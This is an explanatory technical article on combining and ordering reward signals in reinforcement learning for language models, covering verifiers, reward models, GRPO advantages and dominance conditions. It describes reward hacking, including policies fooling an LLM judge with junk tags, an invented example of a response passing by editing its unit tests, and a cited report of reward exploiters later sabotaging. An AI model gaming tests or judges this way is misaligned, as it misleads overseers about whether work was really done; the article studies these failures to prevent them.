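# Layered rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: ordering hard rules, verifiers, reward models and shaping terms

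## What is a layered reward, and what does each layer do?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Language models usually go through it after they have learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to follow instructions from worked examples. The score, or reward, often comes from several sources. A program may check whether an answer is correct, a second model may grade how helpful it is, and a small bonus may favour short answers. A layered reward is built from several such signals, some of which the designer intends to outrank others. The term covers a family of designs rather than one standard algorithm, and published versions differ in which signals they use, how they rank them, and whether all the signals apply to the same response.

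The ranking matters because the signals can conflict. Code that passes its tests may be unreadable, and a fluent, well-organised answer may be wrong. If the designer just adds the scores, a high score on one signal can offset a failure on another, and training to maximise the total will tend to produce responses that exploit this.

### How the training works

The policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes training on checkable tasks as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, take gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeat over the same data. A gradient step is a small change to the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output. Lambert writes the change as a product of two factors:

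$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the prompt, *a* is the response (treated as a single action), and θ is the parameters of the policy π. The gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely. Ψ measures how good the response was. The update makes the response more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

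The raw reward is a clumsy choice for Ψ. If every response earns something between 1 and 2, training pushes all of them upward, and good and bad responses differ only in how hard the push is. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains is the advantage, a measure of how much better a response is than the average. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the DeepSeekMath model, takes its baseline from other responses to the same prompt. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, give the calculation for a group of *G* responses with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G:

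$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a program checks four responses, accepts three and rejects one, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted response has an advantage of about +0.58, and the rejected one has an advantage of about −1.73. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

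Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. When all four responses pass, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, as Wang and colleagues point out. The denominator is also zero in this case, so *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GRPO also applies one advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so a bad step inside an accepted solution is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

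The basic formula takes a single number per response, so the designer of a layered reward has to decide how to combine several signals into one *r*. Dividing by σ then rescales the result, which can disturb the intended order.

### The four layers

A hard rule is meant to cancel all other reward when a response breaks it. For example, the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes training a ten-billion-parameter model for text and images with a reward that falls to zero when a check detects fabricated references or links. ThinkPrune, a method described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives no reward to any response that exceeds a token limit, and tightens that limit with each round of training.

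A hard rule prevents quality elsewhere in a response from making up for a breach. However, a response that barely breaks the rule scores as low as a worthless one, so the reward gives no information about how to improve. The rule also covers only breaches that its designer foresaw and its detector finds. The STEP3 report lists its citation check among a set of model-based penalties, which suggests that an absolute penalty can depend on a fallible judgement about whether a breach occurred. If that judgement wrongly finds a breach, a good response loses its entire reward.

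A verifier, normally a program, checks whether a response is correct and accepts or rejects it. For mathematics, the program in Lambert's example extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the answer 77 earns a reward of 1. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests that run the submitted function on known inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function on three inputs and gives a reward of 1 only if all three results are right, though some setups give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

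A verifier that compares two numbers has the great advantage of being unaffected by confident prose or tidy layout. But it needs a task with a checkable answer, usually cannot distinguish a good correct solution from a poor one, and certifies only what it examines. A function that returned the right values for Lambert's three test inputs and nonsense for every other input would earn full reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately creates such a gap in its language-model experiment. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, producing a string of twelve, but the verifier compares only the last pair. A response that gets only the last replacement right can therefore earn as much as a fully correct one.

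Some verifiers are themselves models. For general visual tasks, the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, to check answers. The report's reasons are that the model recognises equivalent answers in different notation, handles imperfect reference answers better than string matching does, and can penalise a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. However, a model's checks are less exact than a program's.

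A reward model is a learned model that gives a response a graded score. It is usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the one that a person or another model preferred. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Only differences between scores are therefore meaningful, and a score of 0.7 on its own is not a probability of being correct. The STEP3 report describes a generative reward model that compares the policy's response with one from a stronger teacher model, writes out its reasoning about the comparison, and then produces a score.

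Reward models make it possible to train on tasks that have no single right answer, such as Lambert's example of explaining opportunity cost, and they can distinguish between two responses that a verifier would score the same. But they are approximations learned from a finite sample. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second on its labels, and optimized against the second. They found that too much optimization against the second model could lower the score from the first.

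A judge, a language model prompted to score a response, often plays the same role. Using a judge avoids training a separate scorer, but Yang and colleagues list known biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position, and limited reliability on complicated factual questions.

The last layer is the shaping term, a small extra reward or penalty meant to guide learning or style. DAPO, a 2025 modification of GRPO, penalises responses that exceed a length threshold, and the penalty grows with the excess. The STEP3 recipe penalises switching between languages and answering in a language other than the question's. Shaping terms take little compute and cover qualities that a correctness check ignores. They can also guide the model during a long solution when the main reward arrives only at the end.

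Each shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, as Yang and colleagues point out. A bonus for the appearance of rigour may produce transition words and logical markers with no reasoning behind them. Even a harmless term can draw effort away from the task. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one reward for the correct answer and another for the required format. Ordinary training reached 52.1% accuracy, while training with a penalty on large gradients reached 56.2%, with slightly worse formatting. They interpret the difference as a sign that the first policy had concentrated too much on the easier reward. That seems plausible, but the gradient penalty may help in other ways too,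 so the format term may not account for the whole four-point gap.

The consequence a designer attaches to a signal determines its layer, so signals that measure the same thing can belong to different layers. Length, for example, is a hard rule in ThinkPrune and a shaping term in DAPO.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in ways that do not meet the purpose of the task. Yang and colleagues retell a well-known early case from a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items as well as winning. The trained agent circled a small area, kept collecting the same items, and never finished the race. Lambert attributes the general problem to reinforcement learning being a strong optimizer, which extracts whatever increase in reward the setup allows, whether or not the designer wanted it.

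Researchers define reward hacking in different ways. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses the term for a policy that raises the reward it is trained on while the true objective falls. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the stand-in reward does worse on the true reward than a given base policy.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows that the choice can matter. They replaced the program that checked GSM8K answers with a small language model as judge, which was given the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. In runs without regularization, the policy learned to fool the judge with tricks such as unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. A 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9% after it, which is hacking by either definition. The same model trained against the program reached 72.9%.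 A half-billion-parameter model rose from 3.0% to 20.7% with the judge, but its accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept climbing. That later stretch of training counts as hacking under the first definition but not under the second, because the model still finished above where it began.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, this holds only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A layered reward that departs from the true goal anywhere falls under this result. Ordering the signals may prevent many hacks, and training may never find the others, but ordering alone cannot guarantee that more reward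 is always better.

The damage may extend beyond the task. Yang and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit rewards went on to misbehave in more serious ways, including sabotage.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a policy must write a function, and unit tests serve as the verifier. A response that passes the tests receives a reward of 1. A reward model scores the quality of the code between 0 and 1, and that score is multiplied by 0.2 and added to the reward. A short response adds another 0.05. For one prompt, the policy produces four responses, one of which (C) passes only because it edited the tests.

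| Response | Tests | Quality score | Length | Plain sum | With hard rule and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | 0.4 | long | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| B | fails | 0.9 | short | 0.23 | 0 |
| C | passes after editing the tests | 0.8 | short | 1.21 | 0 |
| D | passes | 0.7 | short | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Response C, which cheats by editing the tests, ranks first under the plain sum. The GRPO formula turns the four totals into advantages of about +0.70 for C, +0.65 for D, +0.38 for A and −1.72 for B, so training reinforces editing the tests most strongly. A, C and D all pass the verifier, so the smaller signals determine their order. C's total is 0.02 higher than D's, entirely because the reward model gave C's code a slightly higher score.

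The last column adds a hard rule and a gate. The hard rule gives zero reward to a response that edits the tests. The gate here includes the quality score and the brevity bonus only if the tests pass. The advantages become about +1.09 for D, +0.90 for A, and −1.00 for both B and C.

The hard rule accounts for the change in C. Without the gate, it would have moved C from first place to last, behind B, which would have kept its 0.23. The gate alone would have left C in first place with 1.21, because C counts as having passed. If the edit goes undetected, the hard rule has no effect either.

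The gate removes B's 0.23, so B's reward no longer depends on how the designer weights the quality score. Without the gate, B was already last among the honest responses, and at these weights the two lower signals add up to at most 0.25, too little to lift a failing response above a passing one. But if the designer multiplied the quality score by 2 instead of 0.2, B would earn 1.85 without the gate and A only 1.80, and the failing response would outrank a working one.

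The gate also changes what happens when no response passes. Take a group of two failing responses: B, with a reward of 0.23, and a long response with a quality score of 0.4 and a reward of 0.08. Under the plain sum, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as a pass and a fail would receive in a group of two, because the formula divides by the group's spread. Training would then push firmly towards short, polished code that does not work. The gate sets both rewards to zero, so the pair produces no update from reward. The policy then learns nothing from that prompt, which is a drawback on hard tasks.

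The reward model and the brevity bonus separate D from A, as intended. D scores 0.11 higher, with 0.06 from the quality score and 0.05 from length. Without those two signals, the honest passing responses would tie, and training would not favor the better code.

### Ways to combine the signals

A sum adds the signals with chosen weights, so a high score on one can offset a low score on another. A gate applies a lower-ranked reward only if a higher-ranked check has passed. A band confines a lower-ranked score to a fixed interval, say 0 to 0.25 for rejected responses and 1 to 1.25 for accepted ones, so a rejected response cannot score above an accepted one. A constraint limits one quantity and maximizes another within that limit, often through a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies. A fallback uses a lower-ranked signal only where the higher-ranked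 one provides nothing to learn from.

Examples of the last two already exist for language models. LEASH, described in the survey by Yang and colleagues, treats response length as a constraint and adjusts the length penalty during training. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a fallback that uses a learned model's scores for individual reasoning steps only when the verifier gives no learning signal and the ordinary GRPO update would collapse. When the same step scores were the whole reward, they rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat. The prompts were deliberately hard, and every method's accuracy stayed close to zero, so the flat accuracy alone proves little, but the rapid rise in step scores alongside it is more informative.

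Yang and colleagues find that when several objectives compete, practitioners usually combine them in a fixed weighted sum. Some well-known recipes instead separate the signals by time or by task. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of how DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained, the first stage of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards, for accuracy, format and consistent language. The second stage added preference-based reward models. For the earlier R1-Zero, the developers had avoided learned reward models because they expected the model to hack them during large-scale training.

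The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes a similar sequence, with 600 iterations on tasks with checkable answers and then 300 on open-ended ones. The second stage leaves out prompts with a checkable answer, so the verifiers and the preference model never score the same response. Signals are ranked within a single reward only in that second stage, where a fabricated citation cancels any reward the preference model would have given.

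## Why should signals that are harder to fool come first?

Every signal in a layered reward makes mistakes, and the argument for ranking signals by how hard they are to fool is that training amplifies some of those mistakes. A mistake about a response the policy never writes does no harm, but if the policy happens to write a response that a signal wrongly rewards, each update makes that mistake more common.

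A simplified policy shows this exactly. Suppose the policy picks from a fixed list of responses and has one adjustable number per response, where a higher number means a higher probability. On average, a gradient step changes the number for response *i* in proportion to

$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the response's current probability, *r*ᵢ is its reward, and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The first factor reflects how easily the policy finds the response, and the second reflects how the response's reward compares with the average. A real language model shares its parameters across all responses, so it follows this formula only loosely and can apply a trick learned on one prompt to another.

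Ranking the signals limits how much a response can earn by fooling a lower-ranked one. Suppose a response that the verifier accepts earns at least 1, and the reward model can give a rejected response at most 0.2. A rejected wrong answer that completely fools the reward model earns 0.2. Once more than a fifth of the policy's responses pass the verifier, the average reward is above 0.2 and training makes that wrong answer less likely. Below that pass rate, it can still become more likely. But a wrong answer that fools the verifier earns at least 1, whatever the lower-ranked signals give it. The signal whose mistakes the policy is least likely to find should therefore come first.

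The signal that is hardest to fool need not be the most accurate one on ordinary responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a high score and real quality tend to go together early in training. Stronger optimization then moves the policy towards kinds of response that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. A graded score can also lead the policy to an exploit gradually, because each step closer may score slightly higher. A pass-or-fail check gives no reward for a near miss, so the policy has to produce a complete exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

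A policy can fool a program too, so how hard a signal is to fool depends on what the policy can access. For example, the same unit tests are much harder to fool for a model that can only submit a function than for an agent that can edit the test files.

### A comparison of checkers

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares several checkers on mathematics problems whose answers are hard to verify. The comparison motivates HERO, a method that confines a reward model's scores to bands set by a verifier. Half of the 250 problems came from olympiads and a standard test set, and were chosen because checkers tend to fail on their answer formats. The other half were problems that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved less than 5% of the time. Three language models answered the problems, giving 750 responses.

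Recall is the share of correct responses that a checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. The researchers counted a response as accepted by the reward model if its score reached a chosen threshold.

| Checker | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify library | program | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
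| math_verify (verl) | program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| general-verifier | model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | reward model | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | reward model | 84.2% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | reward model | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | reward model | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

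The percentages imply that about 387 responses were correct and 363 were wrong. At threshold 1, the reward model accepted about 355 of the correct responses and 168 of the wrong ones. The version of math_verify in verl, an open-source training library, accepted about 265 correct responses and no wrong ones. With the threshold raised to 7, the reward model accepted fewer correct responses than math_verify and still accepted about 66 wrong ones.

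Accuracy is a poor guide to the order of the signals because it counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers equally. At threshold 3, the reward model is more accurate than the Math-Verify library, yet it accepts a third of the wrong responses, while the library accepts fewer than 2%. Rejecting a correct answer withholds reward that the policy deserved, but accepting a wrong one rewards the error, and the policy can learn to produce more answers of the same kind.

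However, this comparison tests fixed responses. The researchers had not trained the three models against these checkers, so the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes rather than answers found by searching for what math_verify would accept. Even for ordinary mistakes, zero acceptances in 363 responses is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 0.8%, if the responses are treated as independent. A training run samples many thousands of responses, which would probably include some wrong answers that math_verify accepts.

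Tao and colleagues also examined responses from a policy in mid-training on easily checked problems. For each prompt, they measured how often the reward model scored a response the verifier accepted above one the verifier rejected. The median across prompts was 92%, but on 13.7% of prompts the rate was between 40% and 60%, close to chance. So a reward model that usually ranks responses well can still give almost no guidance about correctness on some prompts.

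### Training on the reward model alone

Training a policy on a signal while tracking an independent measure directly tests how hard the signal is to fool. Tao and colleagues did this with AceMath-7B-RM on four sets of problems, using accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, as the independent measure.

On the hard-to-verify set, the mean reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 in about 100 steps. Accuracy fell from about 0.75 at step 50 to below 0.2 at step 100, and to nearly zero by step 150. On a mixture of hard-to-verify and easy-to-verify problems, accuracy reached about 0.8 at step 100, then fell to nearly zero within another 50 steps while the score kept rising. Accuracy did not collapse on the two easy-to-verify sets. It levelled off at about 0.8 on one and stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 on the other.

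None of these runs used a verifier in the reward, so the difference must come from how the reward model behaved on each set. The researchers point out that AceMath learned mainly from problems with checkable answers, which would make its scores less reliable elsewhere. That is plausible, but the experiment does not separate it from a second possible cause, the way they built the hard-to-verify set. They generated solutions to about 40,000 problems with known answers and drew the set from those whose solution failed math_verify. This filter selects problems with awkward answers, but also problems that the model got wrong. If the policy rarely solves a problem, the reward model is mostly scoring wrong responses, and training reinforces whichever one scores highest.

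The size of the scores also matters when choosing whether to order the signals or add them. The reward model's mean score rose by more than 25 points, so a verifier worth one point in a plain sum would have done little to stop the collapse.

The paper's main results table seems to contradict this. It lists 79.6% on MATH500 for a policy trained on hard-to-verify problems with only the reward model. Neither the 2025 paper nor the conference version, *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), explains how the researchers chose the checkpoint, the saved state of the model they tested. They most likely chose one from before the collapse. The table also lists identical results on all four easy-to-verify tests for the reward-model-only runs on hard-to-verify and mixed data, although their results differ on the other two tests. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match so exactly,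 so one row may contain figures from the other run. The mixed-data run did peak at about 0.8, which fits 79.6%.

If an early checkpoint is the explanation, the table makes the reward model look safer than it was. Its score was still climbing when accuracy crashed, so the score could not have shown when to stop training. That would have required an independent check of the answers, which a verifier provides.

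Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this failure in 2022 as reward model over-optimization. In 2026, Ackermann and colleagues used a similar set-up to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and tracked the trained reward model's errors on the policy's own responses. Those errors fell when the policy's gradient became smaller, which suggested a different way to prevent reward hacking.

### Limiting how the policy moves

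Ordering the signals limits how much an exploit pays. The rival approach leaves the rewards as they are and tries to keep the policy away from exploits. Its usual form is a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

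The reference is normally the model at the start of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model usually learns from responses like those of the starting model, so its scores should be most reliable on similar responses. But the penalty also restricts useful learning, and Ackermann and colleagues note that some recent developers have dropped it when using rule-based rewards. Tao and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero for their four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The accuracy levels suggest that the collapse runs used this model, so the collapse is probably weak evidence about a reward model combined with a KL penalty.

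Gradient regularization, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, penalises the size of the gradient instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\;-\;\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\pi)\rVert^2$$

*J* is the expected reward and γ is the strength of the penalty. The idea is that many exploits are sharp peaks in the score, where a small change to the response causes a large change in reward. If true quality changes more smoothly, a sharp peak means that the scorer is wrong. The paper proves this under certain assumptions. Suppose the true rewards of two responses a distance δ apart can differ by at most *L*δ, but the scorer sometimes separates such responses by more than *K*, where *K* is greater than *L*δ. The scorer's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

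$$2\,\bigl(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\bigr)^2 P$$

where σ is the logistic function and *P* is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. The step from a small gradient to fewer sharp pairs assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy. Text has no obvious measure of distance between responses, so for language models the case depends mostly on experiments.

The main experiment with reward models used three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward models and judged the trained policies by comparing their answers with reference answers. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each model size. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

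| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with a regularly updated reference | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performed best at every model size, beating the next best method by about one or two points for the smaller models and by 6.4 points for the largest. The researchers stopped runs early based on the training win rate, so the row without a penalty may understate how far performance can fall when the policy is unrestrained. General instructions rarely have an answer that a program can check, so a task like this may have no stronger signal to put first, and limiting the policy becomes more important.

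In the GSM8K runs described in the previous section, replacing the judge with the program helped more than either method of restraining the policy trained with the judge. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed to 1.9% accuracy with the judge and reached 72.9% with the program. With the judge, a KL penalty raised accuracy to 55.5% and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8%. With the program, adding gradient regularization raised accuracy further, to 75.7%, so the two approaches can work together.

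The half-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, with 41.0% accuracy for the judge with gradient regularization and 52.1% for the program alone. Adding a KL penalty to the program lowered accuracy to 44.2%, which illustrates how limiting a policy's movement can hurt when its reward is sound. These runs compare a judge with a program, but none ranks one above the other within a single reward.

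Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization also has a weakness. If the scorer gives high scores to a broad region of wrong answers, the gradient there may be small and the penalty could even steer the policy towards that region, though they did not see this in their experiments. A reward model that gave a slightly higher score for every extra paragraph might create such a region. Ranking that reward model below a verifier would limit the gain from padding, whether the region was broad or narrow.

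### The cost of a strict checker

Putting a verifier first also means that if it wrongly rejects a good answer, no score from a lower layer, such as the reward model's, can lift that answer above an accepted one. The strictest program in the comparison, math_reward, rejected about nine in ten correct responses. In one example, it rejected a response that gave the reference answer, *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, inside an answer box. The Math-Verify library rejected a response that listed two correct sets of four numbers in the opposite order from the reference.

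False rejections can remove much of the training signal. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem, four of them correct, and the verifier never accepts a wrong one. If it accepts each correct response independently with probability 10.1%, it rejects all eight about 65% of the time, and a reward based on the verifier alone then produces no update. At 68.4%, this happens about 1% of the time. Real errors are less independent because the form of the answer often causes them, so some problems may never produce a reward, however often the policy solves them.

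False negatives can also push training in the wrong direction. If the checker accepts only one of the four correct responses, GRPO gives that response an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the other seven about −0.38. Training discourages the three rejected correct solutions as strongly as the four wrong ones. Some of this may only teach the policy the format the checker expects, but it also penalises any sound reasoning in those solutions.

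Training on hard-to-verify problems gave results consistent with this. Tao and colleagues report that the verifier rarely accepted a response to these problems, so in many groups every response scored zero. The Qwen policy trained on the verifier alone averaged 47.4% on the four easy-to-verify tests, slightly below the 48.2% it had before reinforcement learning. The researchers had selected the hard-to-verify problems because a solution failed math_verify, which accounts for part of the difficulty.

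A stricter checker is not always harder to fool. In the comparison, verl's math_verify accepted almost seven times as many correct responses as math_reward and fewer wrong ones, mainly because it handles differences in format better. But more leniency can cause false positives. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 accepted all six example answers that the researchers print, including one that listed only some of the required solutions. The verl program rejected that answer and accepted the other five.

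## How can one reward be made to outrank another?

Weighted sums, gates and bands rank one signal above another by fixing the reward for each response. Constrained training and lexicographic optimization instead set conditions on the policy's average results. The choice matters because an order that holds between individual responses can fail to hold between policies.

### Ranking single responses

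Let *v* be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it, and let *s* be the total score from all lower-ranked signals. A weighted sum pays

$$r = g\,v + s$$

where *g* is the reward for passing. A gate pays the lower-ranked score only alongside a pass:

$$r = v\,(g+s)$$

A band rescales the lower-ranked score to a number *s̃* between 0 and 1 and places it in an interval that depends on the verdict:

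$$r=\begin{cases}a_0+w_0\,\tilde s & \text{if } v=0\\ a_1+w_1\,\tilde s & \text{if } v=1\end{cases}\qquad\text{with } a_0+w_0<a_1$$

Here *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the bottoms of the two intervals, and *w*₀ and *w*₁ are their widths. The inequality keeps the whole interval for rejected responses below the one for accepted responses. HERO, introduced in the previous section, uses intervals of this kind.

A weighted sum gives the same protection only under a condition. Suppose *s* always lies between *s*_min and *s*_max, and call the difference between them *R*. For an accepted response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻,

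$$r(y^+)-r(y^-)=g+s(y^+)-s(y^-)\;\ge\;g-R$$

If *R* is smaller than *g*, the difference is positive even when the accepted response has the lowest possible score and the rejected one has the highest, so no rejected response can outrank an accepted one. This is the dominance condition. The original weights in the first section's worked example met it, but the heavier weight on quality raised *R* from 0.25 to 2.05 and violated it.

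The condition requires the lower-ranked score to have known limits. Reward model scores usually have none, so before adding one to a verdict, a designer has to clip it or pass it through a function that levels off.

With more than two layers, the smallest step in each layer must exceed the combined range of all the layers below it. For four pass-or-fail checks, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 work, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. For whole-number scores from 0 to 9, powers of ten work, and each digit of the total is one layer's score. However, the bottom layers soon become tiny. With six such scores, one step in the lowest is worth a hundred-thousandth of a step in the highest, so it has almost no effect on training unless the responses tie on every layer above it.

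Penalties can reverse a gate's order, although bonuses never can. If a length penalty subtracts more than *g* from a passing response, that response earns less than 0 and ranks below every failure. A gate therefore also needs *g* + *s*_min to be positive.

### When the top signal is a graded score

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, prove a similar condition for a top-ranked signal with more than two levels. Their method trains models to be harmless or honest first and helpful second. With *G*ₐ as the primary score and *G*_b as the secondary one, they consider the sum λ*G*ₐ + *G*_b and show that it reproduces the lexicographic order if

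$$\lambda>\frac{2M}{\text{smallest positive gap in }G_a}$$

where *M* is the largest absolute value that *G*_b can take. The dominance condition gives a smaller bound, because it uses the range of *G*_b rather than 2*M*. SPA's scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the lemma asks for a weight above 20, while the range calls for a weight above only 9.

Both bounds depend on the smallest gap in the primary score. If that score can take any value in an interval, two responses can differ by an arbitrarily small amount, so no finite weight works for every pair. A pass-or-fail verifier avoids this problem because its two possible scores differ by 1.

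SPA trains the model on preference pairs without using λ. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, scores them, and produces a refined response from the whole set. The preferred response in each pair is the one with the higher primary score, or the higher secondary score if the primary scores are equal. SPA keeps a prompt only if the refined response beats every original on both scores, so a sum with any positive weights would also rank the refined response first. The order of the two scores therefore matters only for some pairs of original responses.

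The training loss weakens the order further. It weights each pair by the difference between the two responses' total scores. If the preferred response is two points more harmless and two points less helpful, the totals are equal and the pair has a weight of zero. Some of the cases where harmlessness has to outrank helpfulness therefore have no effect on training.

SPA raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14 on one set of safety prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. A baseline that used preference pairs from a 9:1 weighted sum reached the same harmlessness but a helpfulness of only 6.17. On scores from 1 to 10, a 9:1 sum ranks responses almost exactly as the lexicographic rule does. The two differ only when one response leads by one point in harmlessness and trails by nine in helpfulness, which makes the weighted sums equal. If the baseline used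 the same scale, most of SPA's advantage probably comes from its refined responses and filtering rather than from its lexicographic ordering.

A reward can also be called "lexicographic" without meeting the dominance condition. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas and scores each idea on five primary and four secondary criteria. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary ones. Otherwise it counts all nine, to give the model more to learn from early in training. If each criterion scores 0 or 1, an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria scores 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria scores 5. Weighting each primary criterion 5 and each secondary one 1 would make the primary criteria outrank the secondary ones, because all four secondary criteria together would add only 4 points. The first idea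 would then score 19 and the second at least 25.

### What a rejected response earns

A weighted sum that meets the dominance condition and a gate both place every accepted response above every rejected one. They differ in how they treat the rejected ones. Take a group with one accepted response, whose lower-ranked score is 0.1, and three rejected responses with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With 1 for a pass, the formula for GRPO gives these advantages:

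| Response | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, score 0.1 | +1.71 | +1.73 |
| Rejected, score 0.2 | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| Rejected, score 0.1 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Rejected, score 0 | −0.80 | −0.58 |

The sum discourages the highest-scoring failure less than half as strongly as the lowest-scoring one. This helps if the lower-ranked score measures progress towards a correct answer, because the policy then moves towards better attempts. If the score measures polish, training favours well-presented failures over rough ones for no good reason.

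Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, object to both constructions. They argue that a gate throws away useful distinctions among failures, and that a smaller weight on the auxiliary signal makes reversals of the primary signal rarer but cannot rule them out. The second claim may seem to contradict the dominance condition, but it applies to a different sum. They consider methods that turn each signal into its own advantage before adding:

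$$A=A_{\text{pri}}+\alpha A_{\text{aux}}$$

Dividing each signal by its standard deviation within a group changes the signals' relative sizes from group to group. Suppose seven of eight responses pass, and only one response, which is among the seven, has poor style. That response has a primary advantage of +0.38 and a style advantage of −2.65. Even if the style advantage is weighted by α = 0.2, the total is −0.15, so training discourages a correct response.

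Their method, PAPO, adds the two advantages when they have the same sign. When the signs conflict, it shrinks the primary advantage instead. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

$$A=A_{\text{pri}}\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

Because tanh stays below 1 for any finite input, the bracket stays positive and the auxiliary signal can never reverse the sign of the primary one. Responses with a positive primary advantage therefore stay above those with a negative one, while failures can still differ. This protection disappears when every response in the group fails, because all the primary advantages are then zero. The formula for agreement applies, and the auxiliary signal alone determines the update, whereas a gate would produce no update from that group.

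### Why ranking responses does not rank policies

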